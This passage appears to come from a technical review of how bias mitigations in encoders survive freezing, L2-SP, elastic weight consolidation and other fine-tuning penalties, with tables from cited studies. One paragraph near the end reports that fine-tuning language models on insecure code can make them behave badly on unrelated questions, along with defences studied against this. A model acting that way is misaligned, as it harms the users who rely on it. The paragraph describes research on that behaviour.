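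If the first team cares about error rates, it can aim instead to make the representation independent of the group among texts with the same label. Madras and colleagues do this by giving the adversary the correct label along with the representation. They prove that the best adversary's performance then limits the sum of the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates.

That proof uses the upstream label. If the first team's label was "hateful" and the second team's is "breaks our rules on harassment", two texts with the same new label may have different old ones, and the proof no longer applies. If the population stays the same, demographic parity carries over to a new label, but equal error rates do not.

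The choice of fairness criterion makes a large difference even without a new label. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) compares versions of the Madras method on Adult, a census dataset used to predict income. The version trained for demographic parity had a gap of 0.029 in positive predictions, and its error-rate gaps added up to 0.244. Training for equalised odds reduced the sum of the error-rate gaps to 0.074 but increased the gap in positive predictions to 0.125.

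### Group information that mitigation hides

Some mitigation methods remove the most visible sign of group information and leave the rest in place. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) demonstrated this with two sets of de-biased word vectors, each produced by a different method. Both methods defined gender bias as a word's position along the line from "she" to "he". One set that position to zero for words that should be neutral. The other trained the vectors to collect gender information in a single coordinate, which users could then drop.

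Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before de-biasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and asked a standard clustering algorithm to sort the de-biased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy for the first method and 85.6% for the second. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others:

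| Word vectors | Accuracy without de-biasing | Accuracy with de-biasing |
|---|---|---|
| gender component set to zero | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| gender coordinate dropped | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The gender information survives because de-biasing barely changes the distances between ordinary words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A new head for sorting job applications could learn from biased examples to mark down "receptionist", and would then mark down "nurse" too, without using an explicitly gendered word.

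These fixed word vectors predate large language models, and the words tested were the most strongly gendered in the vocabulary, so the percentages don't apply to a modern encoder. But the same weakness appears in newer work. A second classifier can often recover the protected attribute when the one used in training could not, as Elazar and Goldberg had found with adversarial training.

Shkabrii and colleagues tested their own Fair Space this way, freezing the trained models and fitting two kinds of probe, which are classifiers trained to predict the group from the representation. On features from CLIP, an image model, a linear probe identified gender with 50% to 64% accuracy across four tasks, not far above chance. A non-linear probe with two hidden layers reached 89% to 97%. On the Adult data, the non-linear probe was almost as accurate on the Fair Space (78.5%) as on the representation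 of a model with no mitigation (79.1%).

The second team's choice of head therefore affects how much of the mitigation it keeps. A linear head can use little of this hidden information, whereas a head with hidden layers can use much more. Shkabrii and colleagues trained their whole model to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive. Without mitigation, the difference in positive predictions between women and men was about 53 percentage points with either a linear or a non-linear head. With mitigation, it was 18 points with the linear head and 23 with the non-linear one. Most of the benefit remained even with the non-linear head, so a head won't necessarily use all the information it could.

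More thorough removal seems possible. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) used a gradient reversal layer to pretrain a model that makes predictions for tables of data. They then tested how well a probe could recover gender, race or age from the model's representations of census records. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.746 on a similar model without mitigation and 0.542 on theirs at its strongest setting. They describe the probe as XGBoost, which can find non-linear patterns, but their results table calls it linear. However, the user has to supply examples labelled by group, so the second team would need labels that hate-speech datasets usually lack.

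### Training a fresh head

Shi and colleagues tested whether the benefit depends on the original head. They trained an encoder and head with a version of their penalty that aimed at equal error rates. They then froze the encoder, discarded the head, and trained a new one with a single hidden layer and no fairness term. The gap in the table is the root mean square of the TPR gaps over all classes.

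| Dataset and task | Groups | Accuracy: no mitigation | Accuracy: original head | Accuracy: fresh head | Gap: no mitigation | Gap: original head | Gap: fresh head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | gender | 77.7 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Bank, deposit sales | age | 90.7 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Bias in Bios, occupation | gender | 79.8 | 77.9 | 77.8 | 15.6 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
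| MOJI, mood of tweets | dialect | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 39.0 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| CelebA, wavy hair | gender | 83.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 29.1 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Replacing the head lowered accuracy by at most 0.65 points, and wherever the original bias reduction was large, most of it remained. The tweet result is the most impressive, with the new head keeping 98% of the reduction. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad, so any usable trace of dialect would have helped the new head lower its loss.

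The other rows should be read with more caution. On the Bank data, the gap was slightly larger with the fresh head than with no mitigation, though both gaps are small. For both Adult and Bank, the unmitigated model was a logistic regression rather than a deep network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of mitigation from that of changing the model. In a further test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the gender gap in predicting who is young was 26.7 without mitigation and 2.4 with it, but the fresh head doubled the mitigated gap to 4.9.

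All of these heads learned the same labels from the same datasets as the heads they replaced. A second team usually has a new label, and Shkabrii and colleagues tested something closer to that case. They froze three large image models and trained a small network on top of each to predict whether a person has high cheekbones, with gender as the group. They then froze the small network too and trained a new linear head to predict whether the person is young, without using gender labels. They used vanilla transfer as the control.

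| Image model | Average precision: control | Average precision: de-biased | Difference in positive predictions: control | De-biased | Sum of error-rate gaps: control | De-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.5 | 93.1 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 23.6 | 4.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 96.6 | 93.6 | 23.4 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 8.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 95.2 | 90.9 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

The de-biased representations roughly halved the difference in positive predictions but lowered average precision by three to four points. The error-rate gaps shrank even more, although no theorem guaranteed this for a new label. Madras and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that classifiers trained on their representations without any fairness term stayed fair on unseen tasks.

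These conditions favoured freezing. Both labels describe the same collection of photographs, so the population did not change between the stages, and the new head was linear. The first team also needs reliable group labels. When Shkabrii and colleagues flipped 30% of the gender labels in another experiment, the benefit disappeared. The hate-speech case involves a new website, new annotators and often a mitigation method that doesn't aim at independence. In that case, Jin and colleagues found that freezing had no reliable advantage over plain fine-tuning.

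### Freezing keeps unwanted biases too

A frozen encoder preserves whatever the first team put into it, including biases that nobody checked for. To test this, Salman and colleagues planted a bias by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and training a ResNet-18 on the result. They then transferred the network to other image datasets, none of which contained the square. To measure the bias, they pasted the square onto test images that the new classifier had got right and counted how often its answer became wrong.

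With the encoder frozen, the square caused errors on every target dataset tested. Plain fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When the test was repeated with other network designs on one target dataset, the bias again carried over with the encoder frozen. Under plain fine-tuning, most of these designs were less affected than ResNet-18. Adding the square to more of the dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but had no consistent effect on the transferred networks. A second team therefore can't judge its risk from how strong a bias was in the original network.

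Ordinary biases carried over as well. An unmodified ImageNet model associates a chain-like pattern with the class "chain-link fence". Salman and colleagues transferred such a model to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles with no fence class, and overlaid the pattern on the test images. This shifted the model's predictions heavily towards one class, whether or not they had frozen the encoder. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected. They also trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats, using photographs in which people appeared only beside dogs. The network was still sensitive to people after further training on 970 pictures with no people in them.

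The second team could try to remove the bias by balancing its own data. Salman and colleagues tested this by adding the yellow square to target images at random, so that it appeared equally often in every class. Balancing removed the planted bias under plain fine-tuning, but part of it remained when the features were frozen.

The geometry of a linear head may explain why. If the square shifts an image's representation by a vector v, the score from a head with weights w changes by w·v, so the head can ignore the square only if w·v = 0. If v overlaps with features that the target task needs, the head can't make w·v zero without losing accuracy on ordinary images. Plain fine-tuning can change the encoder so that the square no longer shifts the representation.

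That freedom is not always enough to remove a bias the encoder has already learned. In a more realistic test, Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 CelebA photographs, in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They trained a control network on equal numbers of old men, old women, young men and young women. They then trained both networks further on new photographs, half of them old and half young within each gender, in three mixtures: women only, 80% women, and equal numbers of women and men. In every mixture, the network first trained on the skewed photographs relied more on gender than the control did, both with a frozen encoder and with plain fine-tuning.

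## L2-SP: penalising distance from the starting weights

Freezing protects the first team's encoder but leaves it unable to adapt to the new task. L2-SP lets every weight move and adds a cost that grows with the distance. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed it for image networks, to stop fine-tuning from destroying useful features. Training minimises

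task loss + (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2)‖v‖²,

where w stands for the encoder's weights, w⁰ for their values at the start of fine-tuning, v for the head's weights, and ‖·‖² for a sum of squares. The head is new and has no starting point worth keeping, so its penalty pulls it towards zero. Jin and colleagues write the encoder's penalty as β‖w − w⁰‖², without the half, so their β equals α/2 here.

At each training step, the penalty changes the encoder's weights by −ηα(w − w⁰), where η is the step size. This change is zero at the first step and grows as the weights move away from their starting values. For a ResNet with 101 layers, the penalty added less than 1% to the computation in each step. The second team also has to keep a copy of the starting weights in memory.

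### The difference from weight decay

Most fine-tuning code already includes a similar penalty, weight decay, (α/2)‖w‖². It pulls every weight towards zero, but a de-biased encoder's weights are mostly nonzero.

Suppose the word "Muslim" adds 0.7 to a classifier's hate score through a feature that also responds to talk of war. The first team's training cancelled this by giving a weight of −0.7 to a second feature, which responds only to the word. The second team's data include plenty of posts about war, which hold the first weight in place, but no posts that mention Muslims, so the task loss doesn't depend on the second weight. Weight decay shrinks that weight towards zero, and the bias returns even though the data contain no biased examples. L2-SP leaves the weight at −0.7. The rule that weights cannot move outside the span of the target data therefore holds only when there is no weight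 decay.

How much this decay matters depends on the step size η, because each step multiplies a weight that the task loss leaves unchanged by 1 − ηα. With η and α both at 0.01, 6,000 steps of simple gradient descent shrink a weight of −0.7 to −0.38. At a step size of 0.00002, which is more typical for models like RoBERTa, the same α and number of steps shrink the weight by about 0.1%.

### How far a weight can move

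Li and colleagues analyse the penalty by treating the target loss as a bowl around its lowest point, w*. Real losses are not so simple, but the approximation shows what the penalty protects. Along each axis of the bowl (an eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives), the regularised loss is

½λ(w − w*)² + ½α(w − w⁰)²,

where λ is the curvature, or how steeply the target loss rises as the weight moves away from its optimum. (This λ has nothing to do with the adversary's λ in de-biasing.) At the minimum the derivative is zero:

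λ(w − w*) + α(w − w⁰) = 0,

which gives

w = λ/(λ + α) · w* + α/(λ + α) · w⁰.

The two fractions add up to 1, so the weight ends between the target optimum and its starting value. In their appendix, Li and colleagues omit the factor of one half from the penalty, but their result is for the penalty with that factor included.

Take a group feature whose weight the first team set to 0, and suppose that the target data favour a weight of 0.8.

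| Curvature of the target loss | Final weight, α = 0.1 | Final weight, α = 1 | Final weight, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| λ = 4 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The result approaches that of plain fine-tuning run to convergence as α approaches zero, and that of a frozen encoder as α grows. In between, the penalty restrains the weights least where the target loss is most sensitive to changes in them. If using the group feature lowers the target loss a lot, λ is large and most of the bias returns.

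A larger α would hold down the group feature, but also everything else. The table applies equally to a harmless feature that the new task needs, because the formula doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. At α = 10, a useful weight that should rise from 0 to 0.8 reaches only 0.04 if its curvature is 0.5, while the biased weight, with a curvature of 4, still reaches 0.23.

In the two-weight classifier from the discussion of plain fine-tuning, λ is the curvature of the logistic loss for the group feature. It equals the average of p(1 − p) over the posts that mention the group, multiplied by the share of posts that do. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.16 at a probability of either 80% or 20%, and half of the posts mention the group, so λ = 0.08. Plain fine-tuning moved the group weight from 0 to 0.69. With α also at 0.08, L2-SP moves it only to about 0.34. The model then gives mild posts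 about the group a 26% probability of hate, compared with 20% before fine-tuning and 33% after plain fine-tuning.

If only one post in 50 mentioned the group, λ would be 0.0032, and the weight would move only 4% of the distance with the same α. L2-SP should therefore work best for groups that rarely appear in the target data. Given enough time, plain fine-tuning would move the weight the full distance to 0.69 in either case.

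Second teams seldom train for that long, and stopping early has a similar effect to the penalty. With the weight again starting at 0, an optimum of 0.8 and a step size of 0.01, 100 steps without any penalty take the weight to 0.32 if λ is 0.5 and to 0.79 if λ is 4. A short run of plain fine-tuning therefore protects the same directions that L2-SP protects best, so the penalty adds less.

### Accuracy and memory in the 2018 experiments

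Li and colleagues started from ResNets trained on ImageNet or Places 365, a collection of scenes, and fine-tuned them on smaller sets of photographs. The control was fine-tuning with ordinary weight decay. To measure forgetting, they reattached the original head, without retraining it, to the fine-tuned encoder and tested the network on the original task.

| Target dataset | Target accuracy: weight decay | Target accuracy: L2-SP | Points lost on the original task: weight decay | Points lost: L2-SP |
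|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP improved accuracy on every target and greatly reduced forgetting. The loss of 24.1 points on Places 365 is about 44% of the original network's accuracy of 54.7%. The two Caltech rows suggest that target accuracy improves more when there are fewer labelled examples.

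Freezing the first layers of the network and training the rest helped considerably when combined with weight decay, but no number of frozen layers did better than L2-SP with nothing frozen. Adding partial freezing to L2-SP brought little benefit.

These figures measure accuracy and retention of the original task, not fairness. A network can stay accurate on its original task and still treat groups differently on the new one. Li and colleagues also chose α for its effect on target accuracy, as most second teams would, but the value that gives the best accuracy may not leave the least bias.

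They also measured something more relevant to de-biasing, which is how well each unit's activations before fine-tuning predicted its activations afterwards. With L2-SP, the R² (the share of variation explained) was close to 1 in the first layers but fell to about 0.6 in the deepest ones. With weight decay, it was much lower. Adversarial de-biasing acts on the encoder's final representation, and an R² of 0.6 there means the representation can change enough for group information to return.

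### When the old features don't suit the new task

Later work found that L2-SP can lower target accuracy. Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, fine-tuned an ImageNet model on four small datasets and searched for the best settings for each. The third column below is the accuracy of a new head on the frozen encoder minus the accuracy of a whole network trained from random weights.

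| Target dataset | Weight decay | L2-SP | Advantage of frozen features over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 256 (general objects) | 83.69 | 84.52 | +16.2 |
| Describable Textures | 77.30 | 78.32 | +7.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 94.59 | 94.42 | −28.5 |
| Aircraft | 93.78 | 93.29 | −28.9 |

The losses on cars and aircraft are small, and the loss on cars is little more than the variation between runs, but they fit a pattern. L2-SP improved accuracy when the pretrained features already suited the new task and reduced it otherwise. Visual similarity to ImageNet mattered less. Plested and colleagues chose the textures dataset because it looked very different from ImageNet, yet L2-SP improved accuracy there. A standard measure of dataset similarity also failed to predict the results, rating aircraft as closer to ImageNet than textures were.

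On aircraft, applying L2-SP only to the lower layers, with weight decay on the upper ones, raised accuracy to 93.86 and removed the disadvantage. This fix is awkward for a team trying to preserve a mitigation, because the upper layers produce the representation that the first team de-biased, and L2-SP would no longer keep them close to their starting weights. A team that tunes for accuracy alone would also tend to choose a very small α on such a task; the best default setting was 0.0001 on both cars and aircraft, compared with 0.01 on Caltech.

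### Weighting each change by its importance

L2-SP charges the same for moving any weight by a given amount, whether the model's predictions depend on that weight heavily or not at all. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, multiplies each squared change by an estimate of the weight's importance:

(α/2) Σ Fⱼ(wⱼ − wⱼ⁰)².

Fⱼ is the Fisher information for weight j. To estimate it, Li and colleagues run examples from the earlier task through the starting model and calculate how sensitive the log-probability of each possible answer is to a small change in wⱼ. They square these sensitivities, weight them by the probability the model gives each answer, and average over the examples. They call the Fisher-weighted penalty, combined with their head penalty, L2-SP-Fisher.

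Replacing α with αF in the earlier formula for a weight's final position gives λ/(λ + αF) as the share of the bias that returns. In the two-weight classifier, F for the group feature is calculated with the same formula as λ, but on the earlier texts instead of the target posts. If half of the texts in both sets mention the group, F and λ are both 0.08, and α = 1 stops the weight halfway. If only one in 50 of the earlier texts mentions the group, F falls to 0.0032 and 96% of the bias returns. To protect a mitigation, a team would have to estimate F on texts that mention the groups concerned.

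In the 2018 experiments, Fisher weighting made no clear difference to target accuracy. It did reduce forgetting slightly, from 5.3 points to 4.9 on MIT Indoors and by about half a point on the other datasets.

The second team may not have the first team's data, but the first team could publish the importance estimates with its model. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) recommends that developers of open models do this routinely. It also reports that a small amount of substitute data is enough to estimate a similar penalty for low-rank fine-tuning. The choice of substitute data would matter a great deal for a de-biased encoder.

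Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Spanish and English sentence pairs, using general instruction data to estimate the importance of each weight for EWC. EWC cut the average drop in general benchmark scores from 11.0 points to 1.7. But it did hardly better than plain fine-tuning at preserving the model's ability to follow instructions to translate formally, or to use the opposite gender forms to those in the source sentence. Changing gender forms on request is a test of following instructions, not of bias, but the result should worry a first team because it shows that a model can lose a specific behaviour and still do well on the usual benchmarks.

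Only mixing examples of the same instructions into the training data preserved that behaviour, and even this didn't carry over to instructions with new wording. Training on gender instructions didn't consistently help the model follow formality instructions, or the reverse.

Scholz and colleagues also tested selective projection decay, a closer relative of L2-SP, on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. This method pulls weights back towards their starting values, but only in the parts of the network where an update seems to be heading towards higher loss. Fine-tuning on Amharic translation lowered the model's average benchmark score from 44.9 to 38.6. The score was 40.5 with selective projection decay and 42.4 with EWC.

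### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

The calculations so far used a single feature to represent the group. In a real encoder, information about a group is spread over many features, which weakens L2-SP.

Suppose 100 features, instead of one, each take the value 1 whenever a post mentions the group. To raise the score of those posts by 0.69, a single weight would have to move by 0.69, a squared distance of 0.48. With 100 features, each weight would only have to move by 0.0069, and the squared distances would add up to 0.0048. The scores rise by the same amount, but the penalty is 100 times smaller. An α of 0.08 stopped a single weight about halfway, but with 100 features, 99% of the bias would return.

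A network's weights can also move far from their starting values without changing its behaviour. Many networks contain units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit, including its bias, by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 moves the network a long way from its starting point but leaves every prediction the same. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* that distance between weights need not reflect a difference in behaviour.

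In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how well different kinds of change in a model predict forgetting. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and recorded how much it forgot about clothing.

| Change between the starting and fine-tuned model | R² for predicting forgetting |
|---|---|
| output probabilities on the new task (KL divergence) | 0.96 |
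| weights, squared and weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| internal activations, squared | 0.55 |
| weights, absolute values | 0.34 |

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Measures of weight change were much worse predictors of forgetting, and some models forgot a good deal even though their weights had barely changed.

The strong result for KL divergence comes from a toy problem. With language models, Shenfeld and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of 0.27) between KL divergence and forgetting across its own models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Output change probably predicts forgetting better than weight distance does, but the size of the advantage is less certain than the toy experiment suggests.

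### Penalising changes in features or outputs

If weight distance is a poor guide to behaviour, a second team could penalise something closer to behaviour. Mukhoti and colleagues replaced L2-SP's penalty with one on the encoder's features:

task loss + γ · average of ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀(x)‖²,

where Φ(x) collects the features of an input x from several layers of the current encoder, Φ₀(x) comes from the starting encoder, and γ sets the strength. The average runs over the target training data, so the second team needs nothing from the first except the model.

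They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, on ten tasks. To measure forgetting, they trained new linear heads on other datasets before and after fine-tuning and recorded the average change in accuracy. The table shows four of the ten tasks, with this change in brackets.

| Target task | Plain fine-tuning | L2-SP | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| house numbers | 97.5 (−8.7) | 96.5 (−2.1) | 97.0 (−0.3) |
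| satellite images | 98.9 (−3.8) | 98.2 (−0.9) | 98.2 (+1.3) |
| traffic signs | 98.5 (−0.9) | 95.0 (+1.2) | 97.8 (+1.3) |
| cars | 85.0 (−0.6) | 83.9 (+0.5) | 85.3 (−0.2) |

L2-SP reduced forgetting compared with plain fine-tuning on all ten tasks but lowered target accuracy on nine. The feature penalty reduced forgetting more than L2-SP did on eight of the ten, usually with a smaller loss of accuracy. In all these comparisons, the researchers trained the head on the frozen encoder before training the two together. That step alone reduced forgetting on all ten tasks compared with using a head built from CLIP's text descriptions of the classes.

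A feature penalty matches adversarial de-biasing more closely than L2-SP does, because the penalty and the de-biasing both act on the representation. But the penalty limits the average change across all posts, so posts about a small group have little effect on it. If 2% of the posts mention Muslims, their features can shift a long way before the penalty rises much. A team could give those posts more weight if it can identify them.

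Another option is to penalise changes in the model's outputs, which in one test on language models worked far better than any penalty on weights. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 new facts and 8,000 it could already recall, then tested it on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning. Their output penalty, self-distillation, saves a copy of the model after one pass through the familiar training facts and penalises the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and those of the model being trained. They also tried an L2 penalty towards a snapshot from early in fine-tuning, which differs slightly from L2-SP's use of the weights from before fine-tuning.

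| Method | Old facts still correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 towards a snapshot | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Accuracy on the old facts had peaked at about 93% during training. Stronger weight penalties preserved more of them, but only by preventing the model from learning new ones. With EWC at its highest setting, the model kept 86.9% of the old facts and learned just 44.4% of the new ones.

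Kaplan and colleagues traced the forgetting to overlap between representations. When they taught the model 10,000 made-up facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", its accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points, compared with 2.1 points when the made-up places had random codes for names. A penalty on weight distance doesn't depend on which old facts lie close to the new ones. Fine-tuning could weaken a bias mitigation in a similar way, since the representations of "Muslim" and "Christian" also overlap, though this experiment didn't measure bias.

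Output penalties are hard to apply to a classifier with a new head, because the old and new outputs are for different tasks. An earlier method, Learning without Forgetting, avoids this problem by keeping the old head and penalising changes in its outputs on the new data. The second team could do the same only if the first team published its head along with the encoder.

Output penalties can also block learning that the second team wants. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found that a KL penalty towards the original model largely prevented this, but also impaired learning on a harmless arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. Mixing in ordinary training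 examples worked better overall, provided that the researchers chose examples to which well-behaved models assigned much higher probability than badly behaved models did.

### What anchoring does to stereotypes

Research on language models now uses L2-SP mainly as a baseline. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), for example, compares its method with a squared penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, and describes the usual trade-off between less forgetting and lower performance on the target task. Its tests cover general abilities and mathematics.

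Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, did measure stereotypes, but they tested remedies for forgetting during de-biasing, not during later fine-tuning. They de-biased BERT and Llama-3.2-1B by training on news text with the gendered words swapped. As remedies, they tried adding neutral text and, separately, a KL penalty on the model's predictions at three strengths. They did not test L2-SP or any other penalty on weights. With either remedy, the models still reached satisfactory stereotype scores. Neither remedy reduced the damage to general language ability, and adding neutral text made it worse.

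In a control experiment, training BERT on news text with no gendered words also brought its stereotype score to 50, which indicates no preference, and further training tended to push the model towards reverse stereotypes. Forgetting alone had therefore weakened the stereotype. A penalty that prevents forgetting would preserve both a mitigation and any remaining stereotype, so it could raise or lower bias overall.

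## The direct comparison of freezing, L2-SP and plain fine-tuning

Only one study appears to have compared freezing, L2-SP and plain fine-tuning as ways to preserve a bias mitigation. Jin and colleagues published it in 2021, in the final version of a paper first titled *Efficiently Mitigating Classification Bias via Transfer Learning*. The comparison is in one small table near the end. Most of the paper is about whether a mitigation survives plain fine-tuning, and the table is hard to interpret without those results.

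### Datasets, tests and controls

Jin and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on one dataset with explanation regularisation or adversarial de-biasing, replaced the head, and then trained the encoder and new head together on another dataset with no mitigation. They used six datasets:

- the Gab Hate Corpus, with 22,767 training posts from Gab, about 9% of them hateful;
- Stormfront, with 7,896 training texts from a white supremacist forum;
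- FDCL, with 41,191 training tweets labelled for abusive language;
- DWMW, with 17,994 training tweets labelled for hateful and offensive language (both names are the initials of the compilers);
- *Bias in Bios*, for predicting occupations;
- OntoNotes 5.0, for coreference resolution.

The experiments on bias against group words transferred models between Stormfront and Gab in both directions. Those on bias against African American English transferred models from FDCL to DWMW, and those on gender bias from *Bias in Bios* to OntoNotes.

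Every target dataset has its own test set, but Gab's has only 1,344 posts, too few to give a stable false positive rate for each of 25 group words. Jin and colleagues therefore put more trust in three large outside tests: the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues (IPTTS), the *New York Times* texts and the tweets in African American English (BROD). They report FPRD on the templates and accuracy on the other two. For hate speech, they measure overall performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

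Besides vanilla transfer and direct mitigation, the baselines include RoBERTa fine-tuned directly on the target task, without the upstream stage, and a model in which the embeddings of the listed words are set to zero before fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues chose checkpoints and learning rates by how well the models classified held-out texts, without regard to bias.

### How much of the mitigation survived plain fine-tuning

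The table gives the hate-speech results, with standard deviations over six runs for the two outside tests.

| Target and training | F1 | FPRD, own test set | FPRD, templates | Accuracy, news texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab: no upstream stage | 49.6 | 46.4 | 20.0 ± 5.7 | 72.1 ± 7.3 |
| Gab: vanilla transfer | 47.8 | 47.5 | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 66.7 ± 10.6 |
| Gab: upstream mitigation | 49.9 | 42.7 | 12.2 ± 3.3 | 75.3 ± 4.8 |
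| Gab: direct mitigation | 43.4 | 29.3 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 81.2 ± 11 |
| Stormfront: no upstream stage | 53.7 | 18.1 | 11.5 ± 5.1 | 73.1 ± 10 |
| Stormfront: vanilla transfer | 55.8 | 17.8 | 8.3 ± 2.5 | 77.0 ± 1.1 |
| Stormfront: upstream mitigation | 56.4 | 18.0 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 81.2 ± 1.1 |
| Stormfront: direct mitigation | 51.5 | 13.4 | 3.8 ± 0.4 | 83.7 ± 8.0 |

Upstream mitigation did not lower F1, whereas direct mitigation lowered it by about six points on Gab and two on Stormfront. Upstream mitigation also left less bias than vanilla transfer on every measure except Stormfront's own test set. The strongest evidence for this is the 4.2-point gain in accuracy on news texts for Stormfront, which is nearly four times the standard deviation. The gains on the templates, 1.8 and 1.4 points, are small enough that they could be due to chance.

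Jin and colleagues mostly compare their method with the model that skipped the upstream stage, which makes the method look stronger. On Gab, vanilla transfer, which includes no mitigation, lowered the template score by 6.0 points, and adding mitigation lowered it by only 1.8 more. Extra training on a related dataset apparently reduced this measure of bias by itself.

On African American English tweets, accuracy was 78.8% for the model that skipped the upstream stage, 79.0% for vanilla transfer, and 81.2% for a model with upstream adversarial de-biasing. This was the only transfer between datasets where upstream mitigation beat direct mitigation, which lowered accuracy to 77.5% with an adversary and 76.6% with explanation regularisation. Xia and colleagues' mitigation had also failed on DWMW, which has very few harmless tweets in that dialect.

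Transfer from occupations to coreference resolution failed in practice. On WinoBias, the F1 gap between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them was 8.0 points without an upstream stage, 10.5 with vanilla transfer and 9.3 with upstream mitigation. Mitigation offset part of the increase caused by the upstream stage, but the second team would have had a smaller gap if it had started from RoBERTa.

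Jin and colleagues also split four of the datasets in half and used one half for each stage, so that the texts and labels came from the same source. Mitigation should be most likely to survive fine-tuning under these conditions, but the results were mixed. On Gab, the template FPRD was 10.0, compared with 17.7 for vanilla transfer, and accuracy on news texts was 81.4%, compared with 75.4%. On *Bias in Bios*, the average TPR gap fell only from 12.6 to 12.0 points, though direct mitigation reduced it to 9.6. On Stormfront, the template score improved but accuracy on news texts fell from 74.1% to 69.5%. On FDCL, the mitigated models scored 69.3% and 71.1% on dialect tweets, below the 73.6% of a model trained on the second half alone.

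### Several biases at once

A first team would probably like to publish one encoder with several biases corrected. Jin and colleagues tested this approach by training a shared encoder on two or three datasets, each with its own head and mitigation term.

Mitigating bias on Gab and FDCL together reduced bias after fine-tuning on Stormfront. With explanation regularisation for both biases, template FPRD was 8.4, compared with 11.0 for an unmitigated encoder trained on the same pair. Accuracy on news texts rose from 77.1% to 83.7%, and F1 fell by about three points. Mitigation on Stormfront and FDCL did not help on Gab. Template FPRD was 12.3 with explanation regularisation for both biases, against 12.4 with no mitigation. With an adversary for the dialect bias instead, it was 21.3, slightly worse than with no upstream stage.

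The combined encoders' improvement over 78.8% on the DWMW dialect tweets seems to come from the additional data, although the paper credits these encoders with reducing dialect bias there too. Mitigated encoders scored between 80.1% and 81.4%, while the control, unmitigated encoders trained on the same combinations, scored between 80.7% and 81.1%.

Adding *Bias in Bios* as a third dataset made training unstable. One version cut the WinoBias gap from 9.9 to 4.9, but that figure comes from a single run because the other five runs produced classifiers that could barely resolve pronouns. A version with adversaries for both dialect and gender was more stable and reduced the gap to 8.7.

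Mitigating bias at both stages helped only in the transfer from Stormfront to Gab. When Jin and colleagues applied explanation regularisation on Stormfront and again on Gab, template FPRD was 3.4 and accuracy on news texts was 89.3%, compared with 4.2 and 81.2% for direct mitigation alone. From Gab to Stormfront, template FPRD was 4.5, slightly worse than the 3.8 for direct mitigation alone.

### The three methods side by side

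Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three of the de-biased encoders, each in three ways. They had used explanation regularisation on the hate speech encoders and adversarial de-biasing on the dialect encoder.

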